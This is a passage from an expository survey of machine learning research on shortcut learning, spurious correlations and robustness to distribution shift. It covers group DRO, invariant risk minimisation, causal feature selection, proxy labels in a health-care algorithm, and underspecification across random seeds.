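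In the logistic regression example, the spurious feature's contribution to the score settles at about $\tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.1$, while the core feature's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The core contribution takes about a million steps to become ten times as large as the spurious one. Until then, the model can fail if the spurious feature becomes much stronger after deployment. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this logarithmic rate holds for a class of such problems, and that correction is slower when the shortcut is more reliable.

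To test this in networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, so any effect had to come from the training process. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

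### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, which became a standard test of shortcut learning. The data set consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

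Each combination of bird and background forms a group. An ordinary network classified 97.3 per cent of the test images correctly on average, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 60.0 per cent. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried training for the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the highest average loss in any group:

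$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(\theta, x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare.

| Training settings | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
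|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Changing the objective made no difference on CelebA under standard settings because the network already fitted the training examples almost perfectly, which is also why importance weighting often fails. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network could no longer fit every example, so the choice of which group's errors to reduce made a difference. The 6.7 per cent for early stopping with the average loss resembles the first steps of the logistic regression example, when the model gets every exception wrong.

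Group DRO requires someone to identify the spurious feature and label the groups in advance. Spectral decoupling does not use group labels in its loss. In *Gradient Starvation*, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40 to 83 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent.

### Memorising the exceptions

The maximum-margin solution changes once a model can memorise. Suppose the logistic regression example has 200 training examples, including 20 exceptions, and each exception also has a unique feature of size 10 that is zero for every other example. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1. A model can instead put a weight of 0.2 on the spurious feature, which gives the ordinary examples a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1. Adding a weight of 0.2 on each unique feature raises the exceptions' margins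 to 1. The squares of these 21 weights sum to $21 \times 0.04 = 0.84$, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

The smallest solution mixes the two strategies. The spurious feature contributes 0.54 to the margin on each ordinary example, and the core feature contributes 0.46. The model gets new exceptions wrong because it has no memorised features for them. With more than 24 exceptions in the training set, memorising them would add more to the solution's size, and the core feature would outweigh the spurious one.

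Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found evidence of this in networks. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving extra weight to rare groups such as blond men. Larger networks were more accurate on average, but the worst-group error rose from 25.6 per cent for the smallest network to more than 60 per cent for the largest. The large networks made no mistakes on their training images, so they had fitted the blond men in those images using patterns that did not carry over to new images.

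Sagawa and colleagues found in a simulation that increasing model size no longer reduced accuracy on the worst group when they replaced the spurious features with noise or made the groups equally large. Their theory assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. A model that relies on the core feature must then memorise a fixed share of all examples, while one that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the examples where that feature points to the wrong label.

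On this account, discarding ordinary examples should help, because it makes it easier for the network to rely on the core feature. Cutting every CelebA group to the size of the smallest left 3.4 per cent of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent. The best network trained on all the data, with extra weight on rare groups, had a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent and an average error of 11.3 per cent.

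Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a shortcut can let a model fit its training data with smaller weights, even if the model doesn't memorise individual examples. Fitting more images with core features takes larger weights, probably because larger samples include harder cases. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the shortcut for most examples and core features just enough to fit the examples where the shortcut fails. They call this a geometric skew. For linear models on their simple tasks, they found no failures when both this skew and the other kind they identified were absent.

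In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can learn a shortcut without having more parameters than training examples. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features: a core feature of size 1 that always matched the label, a spurious feature of size 10 that matched it 90 per cent of the time, and 298 features of random noise. The classifier got every training example right. On new data, it was right for about 90 per cent of examples where the spurious feature matched the label, but only about 30 per cent of those where it didn't.

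The noise features made the exceptions easy to memorise. The classifier can multiply each exception's noise by its label and use the sum as weights. This raises each exception's margin in proportion to the number of noise features $d$, but changes an ordinary example's margin only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, because most of the terms cancel. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution then relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the exceptions are few and the shortcut feature is large enough.

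The core feature determines the label, so with unlimited data the best predictor for the training source would ignore the shortcut. The failure comes from how training selects among models that fit a finite sample, and the shift in the data only reveals it. Puli and colleagues proposed losses that, like spectral decoupling, discourage excessive confidence. These losses rise again when a margin becomes too large, which pushes all margins towards the same value. The researchers proved that in their problem, a linear classifier with equal margins on all examples uses only the core feature if there are fewer features than examples.

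### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates two properties that the simplicity account tends to combine. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the logistic regression example, the spurious feature is 90 per cent predictive, and its size of 5 makes it more available than the core feature.

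The paper's experiments used synthetic data in which the two properties varied independently. Networks sometimes relied on the more available feature even when another was more predictive. The paper reports that standard vision networks also rely on non-core features in realistic images more than the statistics of the data justify. Its theory predicts this bias for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs but not for a linear one. Linear models can still favour shortcuts in other settings, as Puli and colleagues' classifier shows.

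How easily a network learns a feature also depends on the training algorithm. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent with Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each parameter. On artificial data, gradient descent learned a straight boundary based on one feature, while Adam learned a bent boundary that used two. Adam also gave better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two language data sets. The paper's proofs cover only simplified versions of Adam.

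*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that using the whole training set at each step favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours core features. This is not always true, since LaBonte and Muthukumar trained their network on small batches and it still learned the shortcut.

### When more data or less balance helps

More training data brings more exceptions, but it does not always favour the core feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is

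$$\text{bits to describe the rule} + N \times \text{bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits per label. A perfect core rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves none. The core rule becomes shorter overall at $900/0.47 \approx 1{,}900$ examples. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, the switch comes only at about 11,000.

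The same trade-off can also favour a shortcut over the core rule. If a complicated cue specific to the training source predicts the labels even better than the core rule, then with enough data its better predictions will outweigh its longer description. Marty and colleagues tested both cases with handwritten digits, using colour as the simple cue and a set of small watermarks as the complicated one. With more data, networks moved from colour to shape in one experiment and from shape to watermarks in the other. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

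The predictions depend on the networks more than this figure suggests, because Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's length from how quickly networks learned it in isolation. The theory therefore does not predict which features will be simple. It also assumes that a model uses one kind of feature at a time, but the networks switched gradually from one kind to another.

Balancing the groups can also backfire. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest integer was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if the network, at any point, correctly classified every exception in a separate test set.

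| Share of training examples that fit the shortcut | Successful runs, one layer | Successful runs, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer networks had one attention head, a unit that combines information from different positions, and the two-layer networks had two per layer. Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger networks quickly learn the shortcut, after which the ordinary examples almost stop changing the weights. At 90 per cent, the exceptions produced about 17 times as much gradient as the ordinary examples in these networks. Fading gradients also cause starvation, but here they let the exceptions reshape the network.

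The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and the one-layer networks had a similar gradient imbalance but did not benefit from it. At 50 per cent, the shortcut gives no information about the label, so the runs that failed there presumably did so because the sum rule itself is hard to learn. With a stronger penalty on the weights, 15 of 21 successful runs later went back to the shortcut.

### Retraining the last layer

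A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with deep feature reweighting. This method freezes every layer of an ordinary trained network except the last, which turns the network's features into class scores. It then trains a new last layer on a small set of examples without the spurious correlation.

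Retraining the last layer recovered much of the lost worst-group accuracy and matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard tests. For large ImageNet networks, a few minutes of retraining on one graphics processor also reduced reliance on background and texture. A new last layer can only combine features that the network already computes, so the earlier layers must have contained useful information about the core feature, and the original last layer had given it too little weight. BERT's failures on word order had suggested something similar.

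The result appears to conflict with the extreme simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found, but the settings differ. Their networks were trained from scratch on data where the simple feature usually sufficed. Sagawa and colleagues' networks were first trained on other photographs, so they probably already had features for recognising birds when training on Waterbirds began.

Retraining the last layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have discarded. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on selected features from every layer and improved worst-group accuracy significantly on several standard tests. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's extreme case, the network barely learns the XOR rule, so there would be little for a new last layer to use. Last-layer retraining also needs balanced examples (*Is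 Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023), and collecting them usually requires knowing what the shortcut is.

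## Shortcuts and causal generalisation

Research on causation offers a way to separate reliable features from unreliable ones when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. It looks for relationships in the data that would still hold if conditions changed. In the 2010s, researchers began to develop training methods based on this idea.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the hospital affects both how many patients have pneumonia, because hospitals admit different kinds of patients, and the style of the metal token in the corner of the image. The graph therefore has arrows from the hospital to the disease and to the token, but none between the disease and the token. The token predicts pneumonia only because they share a cause, the hospital, which is called a confounder.

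Each variable also has a structural equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged. The notation $do(X = x)$ means setting $X$ to $x$ regardless of its usual causes. Seeing one hospital's token on an X-ray changes the probability that the patient has pneumonia, but swapping the token does not. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps were interventions of this kind.

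Many distribution shifts amount to interventions. For example, a new scanner changes the equation that produces the image, but not the one that determines who falls ill. If the equation for the label $Y$ stays the same, a model that correctly predicts $Y$ from all of $Y$'s direct causes remains correct however the other variables change.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

In causal prediction, a model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a person's risk of diabetes from age and smoking. The probability $p(y \mid x)$ that it learns then describes the causal mechanism. Anticausal prediction infers a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. In that case $p(y \mid x)$ also depends on how common the disease is, as with the lung shadow in the earlier example of label shift.

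Researchers disagree about whether image recognition is causal or anticausal. Bernhard Schölkopf has argued that reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention causes the pen strokes. A character in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) replies that people usually label pictures by looking at them, so the image causes the label. Classifying X-rays using labels from biopsies would still be anticausal, because the disease causes what appears in the image.

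A core feature therefore need not cause the label. The shadow is an effect of pneumonia, but developers would still want a network to use it. The shadow is more reliable than the token because the disease produces it in much the same way everywhere.

### Why the average loss rewards a shortcut

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 = \text{noise of variance } 10,\qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } 10,\qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1 .$$

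The task is to predict $Y$ with the smallest average squared error. A model that uses only the cause predicts $Y = X_1$. It cannot predict any of the noise in $Y$, so its error is 10.

The effect $X_2$ contains information about that noise. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals the noise in $Y$ plus the much smaller noise in $X_2$, and the best estimate of the former is $\tfrac{10}{11}(X_2 - X_1)$. Adding this to $X_1$ gives

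$$\hat Y = \tfrac{1}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}X_2,$$

with an error of $10/11 \approx 0.91$. Empirical risk minimisation will choose this rule, since its error is eleven times smaller.

Now suppose that $X_2$ becomes $kY$ plus noise, where $k$ was 1 in training. Neither rule is retrained.

| Link from $Y$ to $X_2$, $k$ | Error using both features | Error using $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.91 | 10 |
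| 0.5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 0.31 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 19.1 | 10 |
| −1 | 70.3 | 10 |

If the link changes sign, the rule that uses both features predicts roughly $-Y$, so its error is nearly twice $Y$, while the rule that uses only the cause is unaffected. But the rule that uses both features remains the better choice under milder shifts, and does worse only if the link loses more than two-thirds of its strength.

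So the value of causal features depends on the shifts a model will face. If an intervention can set $X_2$ to anything at all, only a rule that ignores $X_2$ has bounded error. If the link never weakens by more than half, a developer who uses the causal rule gives up accuracy to guard against shifts that never occur.

### Looking for relationships that stay the same

We cannot tell from the training data in this example that $X_2$ is risky, because a single data set contains only one value of the link. Data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, contain more information. Suppose the variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment but 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. If the model uses only $X_1$, the best weight is 1 in both environments.

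Training for the worst environment does not use this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. Here, minimising any such average gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposes invariant causal prediction, a method that searches for the stable relationship directly. For every subset of the features, it tests whether the relationship between that subset and $Y$ is the same in all environments. It then keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes. Under suitable assumptions, the result contains only direct causes of $Y$, at a stated confidence level.

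Because of this caution, the method often identifies no features. Suppose two environments differ only in the link from $Y$ to $X_2$. The subset containing only $X_1$ passes, and any subset containing $X_2$ fails. But the empty subset also passes, because the distribution of $Y$ has not changed, so the passing subsets have no feature in common. The method can identify $X_1$ only if something also changes the distribution of $X_1$, so that the empty subset fails. The number of subsets is another obstacle, since it doubles with each feature and exceeds a million at 20 features.

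The method also fails on the pair of environments with variances of 10 and 20. It requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, but the errors of the rule $Y = X_1$ are more spread out in the noisier one.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would work on images, where the causes are not listed in advance and no single pixel means much. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it. Write $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

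$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the features. If cows stand on grass in 80 per cent of the cow photographs from one country and 90 per cent of those from another, a representation that includes the background violates the constraint, because the best weight on grass differs between the two countries.

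Solving this exactly would mean training a new classifier for each environment at every step. The practical version fixes the classifier at the number 1 and penalises any environment in which a different number would be better:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big).$$

In the example, suppose the prediction is $aX_1 + bX_2$. Only two rules have zero penalty in both environments, $Y = X_1$ and the rule that always predicts 0. The ordinary loss excludes the second, so two environments are enough to identify the causal rule.

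However, the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, must be large. The best rule for the pooled data has a total error of 1.9 over the two environments, against 30 for the causal rule, $Y = X_1$, and its total penalty is about 0.69. So $\lambda$ must exceed about 41 just for the causal rule to have a lower objective value than the pooled one.

Arjovsky and colleagues also introduced the coloured-digit test on which spectral decoupling was later tried. The training images come from two environments, and colour matches the label somewhat more often in one than in the other. IRM can use this difference to detect that colour is unreliable. In the test images, colour usually matches the wrong label.

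| Training | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM used information about which environment each image came from, but not about which feature was spurious. Its accuracy was still within about six percentage points of that of a network with no access to colour.

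### Too few environments

The method depends on having training environments that differ in the right ways. Suppose there are two spurious features, each equal to $Y$ times some strength, plus noise. The strengths are 1 and 3 in one environment and 3 and 1 in the other. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum is about $4Y$ in both environments, so it looks invariant and predicts $Y$ very well. In a new environment where both strengths are −1, the sum is about $-2Y$, so the prediction has the wrong sign. A third training environment could have exposed the problem only if its strengths did not add up to 4.

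*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) showed that invariant training can fail when there are too few environments to exclude combinations like this. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models but could not prove a similar one for nonlinear networks. The guarantee requires more environments as the number of input dimensions grows. Their synthetic experiments had 20 inputs, for which it requires about 12 environments. They used three, and IRM still recovered the causal weights more accurately than competing methods, so the guarantee may require more environments than are usually necessary.

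### Ordinary training holds its own

Two of IRM's four inventors then tested it and similar methods more broadly. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image data sets, each with several environments. DomainBed is used to compare methods on environments absent from their training data. When carefully tuned, ordinary training on the pooled data matched the best published results across the data sets.

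The comparison depended heavily on how researchers chose settings such as $\lambda$. Held-out data from the training environments are a poor guide. In the $X_1$–$Y$–$X_2$ example, selecting $\lambda$ by held-out error would give $\lambda = 0$, because the shortcut has the lower error in every training environment. Researchers could choose correctly with data from the test environment, but the method is meant for cases where they have none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

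"Invariant Risk Minimization" had already suggested one reason why ordinary training might do well. If annotators label pictures consistently and each image contains everything they need, the correct rule makes no errors in any environment. A large, varied training set then pushes ordinary training towards that rule. The coloured digits did not meet these conditions, because many of their labels were deliberately wrong.

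Later tests support this reading. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and found that specialised methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than ordinary training on data without the added correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that invariance methods are better suited to simple spurious signals that shift strongly, such as colour, than to the subtle, many-sided shifts in DomainBed. In that paper's version of the coloured-digit test, IRM beat ordinary training by 3 percentage points with 500 training images but by only 1 point with 2,000.

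### Do causal features transfer better?

Researchers can test the causal idea more directly on tables of data, because each column has a meaning and they can choose which columns a model uses. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 tasks, such as predicting income in other states or diabetes in other racial groups. They sorted the features using published research. For diabetes, they counted four of the 25 features as clearly causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13, including obesity, were "arguably causal", and six, such as high blood pressure, were effects of diabetes.

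Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, on both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. They usually lost no more accuracy on the new domains than models with fewer features did. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy on new domains in all five tasks that had such effects. IRM and related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features, and invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks.

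This is strong evidence against throwing away non-causal columns in data of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about causation. Nastl and Hardt left obesity out of the strict list because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain, so that list omits one of the main causes of the disease. The theory promises stability only to a model that has all the direct causes. Results from Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, who used the same three feature sets, show how much this matters. The table gives accuracy on new domains:

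| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For every method except IRM, nearly all the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features made little difference, and for two methods they slightly reduced accuracy.

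### Replies to the tabular results

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps and found that many of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relationship to the outcome changed most between domains. Many of the non-causal features hardly changed, so a model with all the features should perform better than one with only the causal features. They concluded that either the causal labels were wrong or important confounders were missing from the data. They also built an artificial data set in which the non-causal features changed sign, and the causal model performed better on it.

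Reddy and colleagues also blame hidden confounders. Suppose $Y = X - 2U$, where $U$ is unrecorded and $X$ varies around $U$. In a region where $U = 0$, both $X$ and $Y$ are around 0. In a region where $U = 10$, $X$ is around 10 and $Y$ is around −10. Within each region $Y$ rises with $X$, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. In such an experiment, IRM and group DRO failed in the same way as ordinary training. Adding a feature that tracked $U$, but neither caused $Y$ nor resulted from it, largely corrected the error. A feature that seems irrelevant can therefore help by standing in for a missing cause.

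More basically, causal relationships themselves may differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. In one of their tasks, models predicted whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. The models transferred better without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, although the skill almost certainly affects the result.

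Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) questioned the tests themselves in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derived conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, there should not be a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new. Yet most of the leading benchmarks show the straight-line pattern that Miller and colleagues found, which suggests that the spurious features in these benchmarks do not shift in a harmful way. In the earlier example, this would correspond to the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ staying well above 0.31.

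*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can result from averaging over many different kinds of test examples, so it need not mean that harmful shifts are rare in practice. A straight line for the whole test set can hide groups of examples for which the spurious features do harm, much as average accuracy on Waterbirds hides poor accuracy on images of waterbirds on land.

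Causal information may also work better as a preference than as a strict filter. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that builds new features for tabular data and favours those suggested by an approximate causal graph. Under shifts between states and years in American census data, its models kept 91 to 95 per cent of their original performance. A program guided by correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three shifts. The two programs differ in other ways, so the causal graph may not explain the whole gap.

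### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a sufficiently robust system must have causal knowledge. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision, such as predicting a label, and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best achievable. It must respond to a very large set of interventions, including random mixtures of them, and is told which one has taken place. If its regret is always zero, then for almost all such tasks its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the reward. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

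The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent sees nothing and has to guess whether $Y$ is 0 or 1. An experimenter sets $X = 1$ and also forces $Y$ to 0 with probability $q$. The best guess is 1 as long as

$$(1-q)\,P\big(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)\big) > \tfrac12 .$$

If the agent switches to guessing 0 at $q = 0.375$, the unknown probability must be $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. If the experimenter sets $X = 0$ instead and the agent switches at $q = 0.167$, the probability is 0.6. These probabilities differ, so $X$ affects $Y$. Repeating this for other variables and combinations recovers the whole model.

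Conversely, anyone with the correct causal model can work out the best decision after any intervention on the world. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the state of the world that determines the reward. This is true of a classifier but not of a robot. A later result listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the theorem to agents whose decisions do change that state.

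This is compatible with the tabular results because the two concern different ranges of shifts. Nastl and Hardt tested a limited number of real shifts, most of them apparently mild for the features that mattered. Richens and Everitt require good performance under every shift in a huge family, which no tabular model in those tests had to achieve. A model can do well in another state and still fail when a mechanism is reversed.

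An agent with a causal model does better by using effects as well as causes if it knows what has changed. In the $X_1$–$Y$–$X_2$ example, an agent that knows the graph and knows that the link has changed sign can reverse the weight on $X_2$. Its error is then 0.91 again, compared with 10 for the rule that uses the cause alone. Using only causes makes sense when a model must keep one fixed rule and its designers don't know what will change.

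That information is rarely available for a deployed model, but a few labelled examples from the new source can partly replace it. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied this case for linear models in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Even incomplete causal knowledge provides a list of feature sets that might be stable. Their method trains one model for each set on the plentiful old data and uses the new examples to choose among the models. In their example, a model that predicts skin cancer from its causes alone is safe for patients with a different skin tone, but a model that also uses a symptom unaffected by skin tone can be more accurate.

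If one of the candidates is good enough and the old data are plentiful, choosing from the list can require far fewer new examples than learning from the new source alone. With 20 features and a permitted excess error of 0.01, choosing can take on the order of 20 examples, while learning from the new source alone takes on the order of 2,000. The method works if the best candidate's error on the new source is lower than the others' by at least about $\ln M / n$, where $M$ is the number of candidates and $n$ the number of new examples. Large shifts tend to create such gaps, as the reversed link does in the small example. Kostin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably pick the better model when the gap is smaller, though a wrong choice then adds little error.

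## Objectives that stand in for the real goal

Causal methods look for relationships that stay stable, but they take the label as given. If the label measures the wrong thing, a model can predict it reliably everywhere and still fail its users. This mismatch differs from the one between average and worst-case loss because here training optimises a substitute for the goal. One way to examine such a failure is to ask whether more data from the same source would fix it, as it would if the model had seen too few examples.

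### Predicting cost instead of need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Many choose the patients with commercial algorithms, which by industry estimates score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one academic hospital, along with their medical records and costs.

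The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care.

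A perfect cost predictor would have the same problem. Suppose each condition adds $2,000 of spending for patients with good access to care and $1,600 for patients with poor access. If the programme admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000, patients with good access need four conditions to qualify and patients with poor access need five. More records would make the cost predictions more accurate but leave this gap unchanged.

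Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
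| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes fairly well, so their accuracy gave little sign that changing the label would nearly double the share of Black patients. Doctors could also review patients with lower scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised this to 26.9 per cent.

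The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of health and cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, with the inputs and training process unchanged. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* says that more data can help when the data are at fault, but a faulty assumption in the program calls for an audit. The new label is still a substitute for need, since medical records may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.

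### Many models with the same test score

Even a good label may not determine which model training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days, so early cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ a day. The values $\beta = 0.3$, $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$, $D = 1$ both give a growth rate of 0.2, and early case counts cannot tell them apart. But if almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the share of people infected at the peak is

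$$1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}, \qquad R=\beta D .$$

This is 30 per cent for the first pair of values and 1.5 per cent for the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would settle the question, but more case counts from the same early weeks would not.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in deep networks. They trained a network repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting models did equally well on the ordinary test, then gave them stress tests, each designed to check a particular behaviour that users need. Large differences between the models on these tests would be a sign of underspecification, as with Miller and colleagues' tissue-sample networks.

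The ImageNet experiment used 50 trained copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million other images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The distorted images come from ImageNet-C at its strongest distortion level, and ObjectNet contains images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
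|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some distortions, the copies' scores varied more than ten times as much as on the ordinary test. The copies that scored best on the ordinary test were not reliably the best on distorted images, so developers could not use that test to choose a robust copy.

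However, underspecification explains only the differences between copies, not the loss they share. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and choosing the best of these 50 seeds would have recovered at most a small part of that. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing only the seed underestimates the problem, since developers make many other arbitrary choices. The BiT figures are especially conservative because all 30 copies started from the same pretrained network.

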